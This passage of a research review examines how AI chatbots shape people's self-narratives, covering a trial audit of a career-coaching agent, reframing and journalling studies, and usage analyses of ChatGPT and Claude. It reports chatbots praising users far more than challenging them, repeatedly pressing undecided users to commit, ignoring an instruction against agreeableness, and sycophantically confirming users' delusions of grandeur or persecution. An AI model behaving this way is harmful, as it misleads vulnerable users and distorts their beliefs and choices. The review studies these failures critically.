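Most chatbot trials report users' outcomes without analysing what the chatbot wrote. Nepal and colleagues audited all 17,930 turns of Soh's trial, which came from 185 participants in 687 sessions. Four of the six auditors had also worked on the trial, so the audit wasn't external, but the team had the complete logs and could link each conversation to the participant's surveys.

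Coders checked each of the agent's turns for nine moves, and a turn could contain several: open questions, closed questions, restating what the person had said, praise or reassurance, challenge, advice, managing the task, demanding a decision, and stacking several questions in one turn. They assigned each participant turn to one category, such as exploring, committing or describing a barrier. They also rated how certain the wording sounded, from 1 to 5, and marked whether the person had drawn a conclusion about themselves from experience.

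Two people practised on 40 turns and then independently coded 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns. They agreed well on ten of the twelve measures. Nepal and colleagues then tested four language models on the turns where the coders had agreed, and used the two best suited to label everything else, one for the ten easier measures and the other for challenge and insight.

In the second study, the agent praised or reassured people in 51.7 per cent of its turns, although it was instructed not to be "overly agreeable". Not counting quick openers such as "Great", it praised people in roughly a third of its turns. It did so about as often when people were describing a bad day as when they were weighing options or typing a few words, and more often after they had committed to something.

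Nepal and colleagues also instructed the agent to ask "gently challenging follow-up questions", but it challenged people in only 1.2 per cent of its turns, and more than half of the participants were never challenged. The earlier version, without this instruction, challenged people about as often. By contrast, the agent kept to a two-sentence limit in 72 per cent of its replies. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o followed only rules that are easy to check, and suggest replacing an instruction such as "don't be overly agreeable" with a limit on praising phrases per reply.

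The figure for challenge is less exact than it looks. A doubt counted as a challenge only if it came from the agent rather than the participant, and the coders found this hard to judge. Their published agreement scores imply that both saw a challenge in about two of the 100 turns and disagreed about seven others. Someone who counted more generously might therefore find several times as many challenges as the model did, but they would still be rare, and far rarer than praise.

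This praise had no detectable effect. People who received more of it seemed to have more career doubts, but they had also been more doubtful before the programme began, and the link disappeared once the researchers adjusted for those earlier doubts. Neither praise nor any other feature of a day's conversation predicted how people felt that evening.

This is compatible with Cheng's experiments, in which sycophantic replies made people surer that they had been right in a conflict. Nepal and colleagues counted praise and reassurance but could not tell whether the agent was endorsing a bad career choice. Their participants were also planning careers rather than reflecting on a conflict. Even the least-praised participant received praise in about a quarter of the agent's turns, so the audit can't show how people would have fared without any.

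### Asking until someone decides

Each activity led up to a decision, which the agent pressed participants to make. In the second study, it asked each participant an average of ten times to choose a goal, obstacle, strategy or step. Nearly half of these requests also contained praise, often for one of the options, so the requests were often not neutral.

People answered about 15 per cent of requests without making a decision. The form would have accepted these answers, but the agent almost always asked again. One participant, asked to choose between seeking advice and applying for many jobs, wanted to do both. The agent asked which one they would realistically try first, and they guessed that they would ask for advice, maybe the following week. Just over half of these repeated requests ended in a commitment. Those commitments averaged 3.82 on the five-point scale of certainty, about half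 a point below the others.

Participants who received more requests for a decision had more career doubts at the end. After adjusting for age, gender and initial doubt, each additional standard deviation in requests was associated with about a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt (β = 0.25). The researchers tested 32 links between conversations and final outcomes, and only this one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. It also remained when they adjusted for how much participants wrote and how long they spent.

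Nepal and colleagues think this pressure best explains the added doubt, but they don't claim to have proved it. The agent asked again when people hesitated, so indecisive people would have received more requests. Suppose Mara can't choose between teaching and going back to page layout. She answers "both" every day, the agent keeps asking, and she ends the week full of doubt. Her indecision could have caused both the extra requests and the doubt, even if the requests had no effect.

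Controlling for participants' earlier doubt helps only partly, because a person can feel confident about a vague plan and then hesitate when asked for three steps with dates. The link between requests and doubt weakened when the researchers excluded the day on which people planned those steps (β = 0.13). They calculate that a hidden factor would need fairly strong links to both requests and doubt, with risk ratios of about 2.6, to explain the whole association. Most background traits are unlikely to have such strong links, but indecision might, because it directly triggered further requests.

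Some of the other results also fit the pressure account poorly. Doubt was associated with the total number of requests, but its link to the number of repeated requests, which ought to measure pressure more directly, was weaker and not significant (β = 0.12). In the first study, the link between total requests and doubt was in the same direction but was not significant either. Before opening the relevant survey answers, the researchers had predicted that people under more pressure would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's advice, but neither prediction held up.

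Even if the requests did cause doubt, they wouldn't explain the rest of Soh's results, because people who received more of them reported slightly more commitment at the end, whereas the agent group as a whole reported less. Nepal and colleagues think the remaining difference must come from something all the conversations shared, such as having to answer a social partner. The same feature may have made Schimpf's participants feel accountable to Leon. It could help people follow through on a goal they have already chosen but hinder them while they are still choosing one.

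An experiment could settle whether repeated requests matter by randomly assigning people to an agent that asks for each decision once or to one that asks again. This matters for ethics as well as design, since pressure to decide is one possible sign that guidance has gone beyond facilitation.

### Happier, deeper or clearer

Other comparisons with writing are more favourable to AI, though they measure different things. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people discussed topics such as gratitude, guilt and depression with GPT-4, and 193 others wrote journal entries on nearly the same topics. People were happier after the conversations than after journaling, especially when the topic was unpleasant. GPT-4 partly matched participants' tone but stayed more positive, and on unpleasant topics participants' messages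 became more positive as the chat went on.

However, the researchers recruited the two samples separately rather than randomly assigning participants. The chat group was on average more than seven years older and had a smaller share of women (43 per cent against 62). The result held after adjustment for age, gender, education and depression, but journallers rated their happiness after about a minute of writing, and chat users after about five minutes of conversation. Someone who has just described the worst period of their life may feel better four minutes later even without a reply.

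The drift towards positive language is perhaps more interesting for a life story than the happiness. An account of depression that begins badly and ends hopefully is structured roughly like a redemption sequence. The chatbot may have helped people find that ending, or they may have been matching its tone, as people do in conversation. Heffner and colleagues warn that a chatbot that steers people towards positive content could distract them from working through a problem.

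*Moving Beyond Review* (2026) describes a better-matched classroom experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 93 students to plan a piece of reflective writing either with a conversational agent or with text boxes containing the same questions in the same order. The students with the agent also had AI help turning their plans into text. They wrote deeper and better-structured reflections, but the advantage shrank in a later test. Because the AI helped produce the writing, a better text is only indirect evidence that the student had thought more deeply.

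Wen and Ma (2026), in *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, report mixed results from 111 Chinese students. AI guidance improved the students' sense of agency and authenticity and clarified their values, while questionnaire prompts improved their wise reasoning. The gains in agency and authenticity are roughly the opposite of what would be expected if AI guidance reduced ownership. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it would be rash to set these results against Soh's larger trial, but they suggest that talking to an AI system doesn't always cause the harm.

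Another way to reduce differences between groups is to have the same people try both formats. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people spent five days talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five days journalling, in random order, with a two-day break in between. The experiment studied attitudes to AI. The design would be riskier for studying self-narratives, because people are unlikely to forget a new interpretation of their lives in two days.

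### Careers and goals are only part of a life story

Soh's trial is the most relevant to self-narrative, because choosing a career often involves deciding who to become. But its main questionnaires measured how far people had explored their career options and settled on one, which in McAdams's terms mostly concerns their goals rather than their life story.

The researchers asked the agent's users how the study had changed the way they thought about themselves, and about two thirds of the 106 answers described no change. Many said it had backed up the plans and the view of themselves that they started with. That fits the agent's behaviour, since it praised users far more often than it challenged them. But the researchers did not analyse the journallers' answers in the same way, so journalling might have left just as many people unchanged. People can also miss gradual changes in how they see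 themselves.

On the first day, when participants talked about their past and what had drawn them to a career, 14.6 per cent of their turns contained an insight about themselves, compared with 2.8 per cent on the planning days. The coders and the model agreed only moderately on what counts as an insight, but the difference is large. Nepal and colleagues suggest bringing people's own histories into every session, which a longer trial could test.

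None of these trials scored life stories that people told before and after using an AI system. Chi and colleagues came close by having all participants write about the significant moments of their year. But they wrote before the AI had done anything, and two weeks later the researchers asked only about the goals.

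## Interviews and field studies of people who reflect with AI

The randomised trials measured goals, moods and commitments more than the stories people tell about themselves. Smaller studies examine those stories more directly. Typically, researchers build a prototype, have people use it to write about something that troubles them, and then ask which of the AI's contributions they accept and why. Most of these studies have no comparison group, so they cannot measure how much a companion changes its users. They are more useful for learning how people adopt an AI system's words when describing themselves, and when they object to those words.

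### Twenty-eight accounts of stress, rewritten

In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) studied reframing, or restating a negative account of an event more constructively. In the summer of 2024, they asked 28 people to write about a recent stressful experience, using a prompt adapted from Pennebaker's. GPT-4o then identified each writer's main thoughts and emotions, looked for distorted thinking, challenged it, and produced a more balanced version of the account that fitted the writer's values. Participants saw only this final version, written in the first person and meant to keep their style.

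They rated their feelings and the text twice, once after writing their own account and once after reading the AI's version.

| Rating | Scale | Average change | People who changed in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 1–5 | −0.61 | 17 of 28 |
| Intensity of emotion | 1–10 | −1.39 | 21 of 28 |
| Positive emotion | 1–5 | +0.05 | 9 of 28 |
| Text fits the self I aspire to be | 1–5 | +0.61 | 15 of 28 |
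| Text fits my current self | 1–5 | −1.29 | 19 of 28 |
| Text feels like my own | 1–5 | −1.93 | 22 of 28 |

The emotional benefit is hard to attribute to the AI. Participants gave their first ratings right after writing about something stressful, when their distress was probably at its highest, as in the expressive writing experiments. Some of the fall in distress might have happened even if they had spent the same few minutes resting. Yang and colleagues had no comparison group that did this, and they report averages and counts without significance tests.

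The drop in ownership is the largest change on the five-point scales and the least surprising, since people were comparing a text they had just written with one they hadn't. They also rated the AI's version before they could edit it, so they might have felt more ownership of a corrected version. The two authenticity ratings are more informative, because many people saw in the AI's text someone they would like to be but felt that it described them less well as they were now.

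All but one of the participants were graduate students, all came from universities in the north-eastern United States, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis or treatment. Each took part in one session of about an hour. So the study can't show whether anyone still believed the reframed version a week later, or how someone with severe depression would have reacted to it.

### A mirror, another self or a stranger

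After the second set of ratings, participants went through the AI's text aloud, highlighting, crossing out and editing sentences, and then answered questions about it. Yang and colleagues found that people understood the AI's role in three ways.

Some participants described the text as a mirror that showed their own thoughts more clearly. One liked the word "often" because "I don't" would have felt too absolute. Another, who had written about a past relationship, said the AI "gave me the word 'beneficial'", which was a new way for her to think about it. This is a clear example of a user adopting an AI system's interpretation, and she experienced it as help with her own thinking.

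Feeling understood by a text is only weak evidence that it is accurate. People readily accept vague descriptions of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect, and "often" is harder to contradict than "never". The participant may still have been right that "often" was the better word.

Other people felt they were reading about a different, more positive or capable self. This encouraged some of them, and one said it made clearer who they wanted to be. But another compared it to watching themselves act in a television drama and said the positive tone made "my dark side seem even darker". The woman who had welcomed the word "beneficial" was annoyed when the text set out solutions in her voice, and asked, "Why are you trying to be me?"

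A third reaction was to treat the AI as a social actor, an outsider giving advice, and to judge it as one would a friend, a psychologist or a stranger. One participant said they could take encouragement to heart if it came from somebody whose opinion they cared about, but not from an AI, "because it doesn't think".

Yang and colleagues suggest that these reactions depend on how closely the text resembles the user's sense of self. A close match feels like a mirror, a partial match like another self, and a poor match like a stranger's advice. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred both the resemblance and the reaction from the same interviews, so they haven't tested whether the resemblance causes the reaction. The same person can also have more than one of these reactions. The participant who praised "often" later complained that the AI was putting words in their mouth. People seem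 to have reacted to particular sentences, so an overall rating of a companion could hide that a user welcomed one insight and resented another.

Much of the disagreement was about whether the text should use "I" to refer to the user. Several participants said the first person made suggestions feel natural or intimate. One man, an international student who had met judgemental mental health professionals, said it felt like hearing his own thoughts. Others would have preferred to be told "You've come this far", because they thought a text in their own voice should match their feelings completely.

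Writing in the first person has a further disadvantage for self-narratives. If Mara's companion writes "You may have found something in teaching", she can see that the idea came from elsewhere. If it writes "I have found something in teaching" and saves the sentence in her diary, she has to remember that she didn't write it. Yang's participants didn't have this difficulty, because they had written their own accounts minutes earlier. *The House with a Million Windows* (Kommers, Hemment and colleagues, 2026) gives the journalling system DiaryMate as an example of a system that helps from the first draft onwards. Users of such a system may have no version they wrote alone to compare with the result.

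### "I commit" and other edits

The participants' edits show which parts of a reframing they could not accept. GPT-4o wrote, in one participant's voice, that they "commit" to embracing their unique identity and values. The participant changed the wording, explaining that committing is hard and that the sentence was "so certain". They might well have been willing to consider embracing those values, but the AI had made it a promise, much as Soh's agent pressed people to settle on a career plan.

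Other participants objected to what the AI had left out. One woman, who had described obstacles and worry up to the last moment, said the AI had reduced her story to "Oh, it had a happy ending" and smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". A coder would probably score the AI's version at least as high for redemption as hers, so a study that counted redemption sequences could record an improvement even though she objected to the change.

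The AI also lacked information. One man's visa status kept him from visiting his family, and the text had him say that he could find ways to stay connected and supported. He called this "empty talk". Another participant corrected a passage because the AI had misinterpreted what they wrote. Both noticed the problem, but the study had asked them to examine the text closely, and someone reading a reframed diary entry before going to sleep might miss it.

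Reframing can still be useful. One participant blamed himself for failing to help a neighbour. The AI described his efforts as part of what the whole community was doing, and he said this made him feel less alone. Nothing in his account suggests that the AI's description was false.

*AI-Mediated Self* describes a study by Fitzsimons and colleagues of American teenagers writing college application essays. The essays they wrote with language models were less personally meaningful and represented them less well than those they wrote alone. Yet the students thought the AI's essays were of higher quality, which made some of them less confident in their own abilities. If the same happens with diaries, people might prefer the AI's version even when they recognise themselves in it less. In a study by Carik and colleagues, autistic participants feared that tools for reducing negative self-talk could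 encourage them to hide their autistic traits. An AI system may sometimes treat a thought as distorted when it accurately describes a life that differs from the norm.

### Asking questions and leaving the writing to the user

A companion can avoid some of these problems by asking questions and letting the user write the answers. *ExploreSelf*, a system built by Song, Park and colleagues (2024), gives users a good deal of control over the questions. The user first writes about a personal challenge. The AI suggests themes, and the user can pick one or add their own. The AI then offers several questions about that theme, and the user decides which to answer. Users can also ask for keywords and comments while they write, or for a summary.

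Nineteen people used ExploreSelf online for 30 to 60 minutes, and their sense of agency was significantly higher afterwards. They said being able to choose themes and questions gave them a feeling of control, and some put off topics that seemed too demanding. Since all 19 used the same system, the increase might have come from writing about a problem for up to an hour rather than from choosing the questions.

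Song and colleagues designed ExploreSelf this way because they think ordinary chat gives the AI too much influence. Chat users have to respond to the last message, which makes it hard to change the subject or see the whole conversation at once. Soh's agent kept asking undecided people to decide, whereas in ExploreSelf they can leave the question unanswered.

A list of options can still influence what people write about. If Mara describes the closure of her desk and the system offers "new beginnings", "self-worth" and "family time", she may not think to add "money". She would feel in control, and would be, but only within a list she didn't write. Researchers can't tell from a higher agency rating whether this has happened.

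In *MindfulDiary*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) tested a journalling chatbot with 28 patients with major depression, who used it for four weeks to talk about their days. To constrain the language model, the researchers gave it separate instructions for each phase of the conversation. The chatbot asked questions, then turned the patient's answers into a summary that looked like a diary entry. Five psychiatrists who treated the patients saw the results on a dashboard, where they could read the conversations along with key events, emotions and scores from a depression questionnaire.

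The chatbot helped patients keep fuller records even when apathy or mental fatigue would have made writing difficult. The psychiatrists said they understood their patients better and felt more empathy for them. Patients also expressed thoughts that a psychiatrist might have found too intrusive to ask about.

These are advantages for people who might otherwise have written nothing. But the patients were telling their stories to a doctor as well as a chatbot, and Tice's experiments suggest that people are more affected by how they describe themselves when others can identify them. The psychiatrists also relied partly on the model's summaries. If a summary made a confused week sound orderly, a doctor might feel closer to the patient while understanding them less accurately. The psychiatrists' reports of greater empathy can't rule this out.

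MindScape bases its questions on what a phone records about the user's behaviour, such as location and activity. *Not All Nudges Land* (2026), a paper by MindScape's developers, reports that undergraduates who used it for eight weeks had significant gains in well-being. A question based on phone data can remind someone of an event they would have left out, but it can also make the event seem important. If the system detects that Mara has stayed at home for four evenings and asks how that has affected her, she may start describing a lonely week, even though she had been enjoying dinner with her son.

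### Letters from the future and a house full of windows

Some systems write about the user from somebody else's point of view. In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), Hayeon Jeon and colleagues studied an exercise in which people exchange letters with their future selves to explore possible careers. Over one week, 36 young adults did the usual exercise, received letters written by an AI agent simulating their future self, or chatted with such an agent. The AI versions, especially the letters, made people more engaged.

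In interviews, participants said that writing without AI was hard work but led to deep reflection. The AI's letters gave them something to contemplate, while the chats gave them specific career advice. According to *AI-Mediated Self*, participants experienced the letters as representations of themselves but often saw the chat agents as friends or counsellors. Both formats simulated the same person, so the user's sense of who is speaking seems to depend on the form of the text as well as its content. This complicates Yang's explanation, which relies mainly on how closely the content resembles the user.

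The greater engagement may not be an advantage. The participants who had to imagine their future selves unaided did more of what McAdams regards as forming an identity, and Jeon and colleagues warn that people could rely too much on the AI. A vivid imagined future can also be distressing. *AI-Mediated Self* reports that people who considered AI "self-clones" living alternative lives feared they would regret the paths they hadn't taken, or blame themselves more. In another study it covers, children were distressed when AI-generated portraits got their gender or age wrong, and some blamed themselves for the error.

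Kommers and colleagues' system is a text adventure in which the user arrives at a mysterious house at night and tells a gatekeeper a true story that still feels unresolved. Inside, the user looks through three windows, each showing the story rewritten by a language model in the style of a famous work, such as Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. In the morning, the user retells the story in their own words.

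Kommers and colleagues based this on restorying, a psychological method in which people retell the same events using a different narrative structure. In earlier experiments, retelling one's life as a hero's journey made it feel more meaningful. The researchers wanted to offer more than one plot and avoid pushing everyone towards a positive ending.

Forty adults in the UK and Ireland tested the system, taking a median of 52 minutes. Before and after, they completed the Narrative Identity Self-Evaluation, a questionnaire about how people use stories to understand themselves. Their average score rose from 4.55 to 4.75, or about 0.4 standard deviations of the initial scores. The rise came mainly from questions about positive themes and about connecting events to the self.

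The study had no control group, and people who have just spent most of an hour retelling a story about themselves may agree more strongly that stories matter to them. The questionnaire also doesn't measure which story someone tells. Mara could score higher because she now sees her promotion as the start of a disaster and understands how it led to everything else.

Unlike the randomised trials, this study collected a personal story both before and after people used an AI system. A program that rates the emotional tone of texts scored the second versions as more positive on average (0.61 against 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1). A second program, designed for literature, measured six emotions, and all of them increased, sadness by about one standard deviation and happiness by less than half of one. So people don't seem to have simply turned bad endings into good ones. They may have written more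 openly about what they felt, or picked up emotional language from the ornate versions they had just read.

The reported data can't separate these possibilities. Participants could look at the AI's versions while writing their own, and Kommers and colleagues do not report how much wording or interpretation participants borrowed. They also give no significance tests for the changes in the texts. Human coders could compare each pair of stories with the three AI versions in between to see whether a new interpretation came from one of those versions or from the user.

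Offering several windows gives users more choice, but none is neutral, because each plot includes a view of why things happen. The instructions for the Austen version said that the protagonist's situation should get much worse before being resolved, and that many of their problems should come from misunderstandings. In that version, Mara's quarrel with her former deputy might turn out to be a mistake on both sides. A version inspired by Edgar Allan Poe tended towards despair.

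Ten experts in AI and narrative also tried the system. They came from the researchers' professional network, so they may have been sympathetic. Several thought the AI's versions were clichéd, and some were annoyed or offended by them. Yet some found even the errors useful, because disagreeing with a version made them think harder about what had really happened. One said the wrong tone helped them "locate my own emotional position more precisely".

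That is almost the opposite of Yang's study, where errors in a first-person text often felt like an intrusion. An obvious imitation of Austen isn't presented as the user's diary, so a person can reject it without first having to reclaim their own voice. Researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, but they could give people the same interpretation in the first person, in the second person or as a scene in a novel, and ask them to tell their story again a month later.

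### What this research studies and what users can report

Only a minority of papers in this field deal with life stories. *AI-Mediated Self* covers papers from 15 human-computer interaction conferences and journals, published from 2013 to July 2025, with nearly 70 per cent appearing in the last two of those years. It groups them by six ways of thinking about the self, and a paper could count in more than one group. Narrative identity was the least common, with about half as many papers as the most common, psychological needs and abilities (59). Typical measures in the narrative identity papers included word counts, how much people disclosed and a questionnaire about expressive writing, none of which would show whether a story had changed from contamination to redemption.

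The review also found that 62 papers raised risks to identity, authorship or self-perception. That total includes concerns about what might happen, so it isn't a count of studies that found harm. The review excludes psychology journals, where most research on life stories appears, so its counts describe one discipline. Its call for longer studies is still convincing, since people may react differently to an AI system once the novelty has worn off.

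Reflective writing is a fairly common use of these systems. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026), a review of tools for tracking and managing emotions, classifies 13 of 45 systems as support for journalling. One of them, AutoJournaling, summarises a continuous series of smartphone screenshots to infer what the user felt. A person using such a system could have a diary without writing any of it, so it would make little sense to ask whether the AI had changed their words.

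Interviews are good at revealing objections. No questionnaire about well-being would have shown that "commit" was the wrong word, or that a happy ending had removed what mattered most in a story. But people can report only the influences they notice, as the woman did with "beneficial". In Li's experiment with GPT-4o, most people noticed no change even though their average self-ratings had shifted slightly. An interview may also create some of the scrutiny it records, since few people normally go through their diary with a highlighter and justify every mark to a researcher.

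Researchers can check some of what people write against records of their behaviour. In *Not All Nudges Land*, MindScape's developers looked for statements of intent in students' journals and compared the students' phone data before and after each one. Stated intentions went with improvement in text messaging, but only in a small set of entries. Across 26 kinds of behaviour, whether a change depended on other people mattered more than how much control the student had over it. If Mara writes that she will make peace with her deputy, her phone data might show that she texted him, but someone would have to ask her to retell what happened in April to find out whether he is still the villain in her account.

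## Evidence from chatbots in everyday use

The people in these interviews and trials knew that researchers would read what they wrote. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bad day may not expect anyone to read it, and probably isn't using a system designed for reflection. Chatbot companies hold the largest records of this ordinary use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published analyses of these records, using language models to sort the conversations so that staff don't have to read them.

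### How often people reflect with a chatbot

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 working paper by the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard, based on 1.5 million conversations. GPT-5 assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using the previous ten messages as context. The topic closest to self-narrative was "relationships and personal reflection". The researchers also sorted messages by purpose into asking, doing and expressing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines expressing as stating views or feelings without seeking information or action. The share of expressing messages is a poor measure of how much people reflect, because under this definition "Thanks, that's lovely" counts as expressing, while "Why do I still feel a fool about January?" counts as asking.

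Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) looked for "affective" conversations, meaning personal exchanges, such as coaching, counselling or relationship advice, that people began out of an emotional or psychological need. The researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations and first removed those used to produce content such as stories or blog posts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. "Should I take the permanent post?" would qualify, but a question about why the last job ended badly might not.

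| Source | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024–25 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
| OpenAI | 2024–25 | Expressing | About 11% of messages |
| Anthropic | Spring 2025 | Affective conversations | 2.9% of conversations |
| Anthropic | March–April 2026 | Requests for personal guidance | About 6% of conversations |

The later of the two Anthropic figures includes questions about health and money, so the two figures don't show that personal use doubled in a year. Only 12 per cent of the requests for guidance, or about 0.7 per cent of all conversations in that sample, concerned relationships.

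None of these categories matches reflection on one's life. A request for advice on how to text a new boyfriend may count as personal without involving the user's life story. But if Mara pastes in a diary entry and asks for a clearer version, OpenAI's classifier might well label it as editing, a category that made up 10.6 per cent of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI (2026) also excludes users who say they are under 18 and those who have opted out of having their chats used for training, who may have the most private things to say.

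The figures in OpenAI's working paper imply more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so even the 1.9 per cent that involve reflection would be nearly 50 million a day.

Personal use also seems to be growing. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work-related messages made up a steadily falling share of consumer ChatGPT use between July 2024 and December 2025. But personal use includes recipes and holiday plans, and some work may have moved to business accounts, which the data exclude. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, the share of discussion about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7 per cent in January 2023 to 3.0 per cent in November 2025. These figures measure public discussion, which may change faster than how people use ChatGPT.

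The companies' figures count messages and conversations, so they can't show whether a few people do most of the reflecting. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed the donated chat histories of 766 people who had also completed a questionnaire about recent depressive symptoms. "Negative self-focus", meaning sustained self-blame, hopelessness or feelings of worthlessness, appeared in an average of 2.0 per cent of conversations among the 195 people with at least moderate symptoms, and 0.7 per cent among everyone else. Participants had about 240 conversations each, so that is roughly five per person in the first group and two in the second.

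A small language model assigned these labels, and the researchers did not validate them. A simple word count was consistent with the labels, as people with more symptoms used more first-person pronouns. ChatGPT also agreed uncritically with these people slightly more often, but the difference did not persist after adjustment for topic and other factors. The questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, but many of the chats were older, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's view of themselves better or worse.

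### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot was disempowering users. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

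A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could lead the user to form false beliefs. It has value judgement distortion potential if the user hands moral judgements over to Claude, for example by asking whether they are a good person. It has action distortion potential if the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for example by letting Claude write a break-up message and sending it unchanged.

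One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe reality distortion potential, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe cases in the other two categories were rarer, but still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

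The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never go back and tell Claude.

The classifier's errors could also make the rates too high. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the severe reality distortion cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

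About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. An average across all uses therefore understates the risk for people who mostly discuss their private lives, including those who use a companion to reflect.

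In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief also scored above average. Ratings were well below average where people had apparently made moral judgements or acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. The high ratings fit the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic replies, although users rated whole conversations, so it is unclear what they liked about them.

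### Which of these categories concern life stories?

Self-concept, identity and ability were among the common targets of reality distortion, and users' own worth was a less common target of value judgement distortion. Other people's minds were an even more common target. Claude sometimes told users that a partner or relative was a narcissist after hearing only one side. If it said the same about Mara's former deputy, it would make the deputy a villain in her story of the job loss without commenting on Mara herself.

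Action distortion is less obviously connected to self-narrative. Some users who sent messages written by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me". They could not fit what they had done into their view of themselves, much as people in Yang's study rejected sentences written in their voice.

However, the study looked for false beliefs, so it could miss most of the changes that matter for a life story. Mara's contamination and redemption stories, for example, contain the same facts. If Claude moved her from one to the other, a classifier could reasonably find no reality distortion, even if Claude had supplied the whole interpretation. The rarity of severe cases is therefore not evidence that chatbots rarely influence self-narratives.

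### Stories of greatness and persecution

In 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail after he tried to break into Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a highly trained assassin. Osler recounts that Chail had told this to Sarai, his chatbot girlfriend on the companion app Replika, and that the chatbot had confirmed the story and reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed him with psychosis.

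Chail's delusion was also a self-narrative, an account of who he was and what he was supposed to do next. A friend who heard it might have laughed, asked where he had trained, or called for help. Osler argues that chatbots built for smooth conversation may not challenge users in this way.

Sharma and colleagues found similar exchanges in groups of Claude transcripts. To protect privacy, they published summaries written by a language model, with illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotations. In one group, users said they were prophets, chosen ones or God, and Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". In another, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. These persecution conversations often lasted 30 or more exchanges.

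In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common mechanism was Claude's sycophantic validation of users' beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically, a user stated a belief and asked Claude to confirm it, Claude did, and the user came back with a larger claim. Some users then acted on these beliefs by ending relationships, moving home or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret.

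A detailed case can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusional story, what it wrote, and whether the story grew afterwards. It can refute a claim that a particular system always challenges such beliefs. But it can't show what the person would have believed or done without the chatbot. Chail might have gone to Windsor anyway, or hesitated if Sarai had doubted him. People with a fixed belief may also seek out listeners who agree with them, so the chats may be partly a symptom of the illness.

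A case would be stronger evidence that a chatbot caused a belief if records showed that the belief first appeared during the chats, weakened when the person stopped using the chatbot, and returned when they started again. Even then, the belief may have weakened for another reason, because people often begin treatment or move in with family when they stop using the chatbot.

Cases are even weaker evidence of frequency, because nobody publishes a report on a user whose chatbot talked them out of a delusion, or on one who ignored the chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in 10,000 develops a psychotic illness each year and that chatbots do not change that rate. There would still be 70,000 new cases a year among the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025. Many of these people would presumably have discussed their delusions with it, and journalists could find hundreds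 of alarming transcripts even though the chatbot had caused none of the illnesses.

Unlike single cases, the Claude transcripts provide a denominator, but it counts conversations rather than users, and one very ill person might account for dozens of them. The category of severe reality distortion also includes fabricated facts that have nothing to do with the user's identity, so 0.076 per cent is not the rate of delusional self-narratives. The researchers examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell how long a user who claimed to be a prophet had believed it.

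Developers can change how often a model validates a user's story. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the 2026 conversations about personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Claude was also more sycophantic after users pushed back. The company then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations in which users pushed back. It tested models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had changed too, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new data.

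In one of the company's examples, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An earlier model changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

### The plots that language models prefer

Validation mostly strengthens a story the user already has. A model could also change that story by steering different users towards the same kind of ending. Researchers can look for this tendency in fiction by asking people and models to write from the same premise.

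In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) used a language model to work out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories by human authors. Five models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, then wrote stories from these prompts. The Gemini model also answered 304 questions about every story, including its own, such as how often the story jumped in time and how openly it stated its moral. In a check of 240 of these answers, the model agreed closely with human readers.

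| Feature of the story | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
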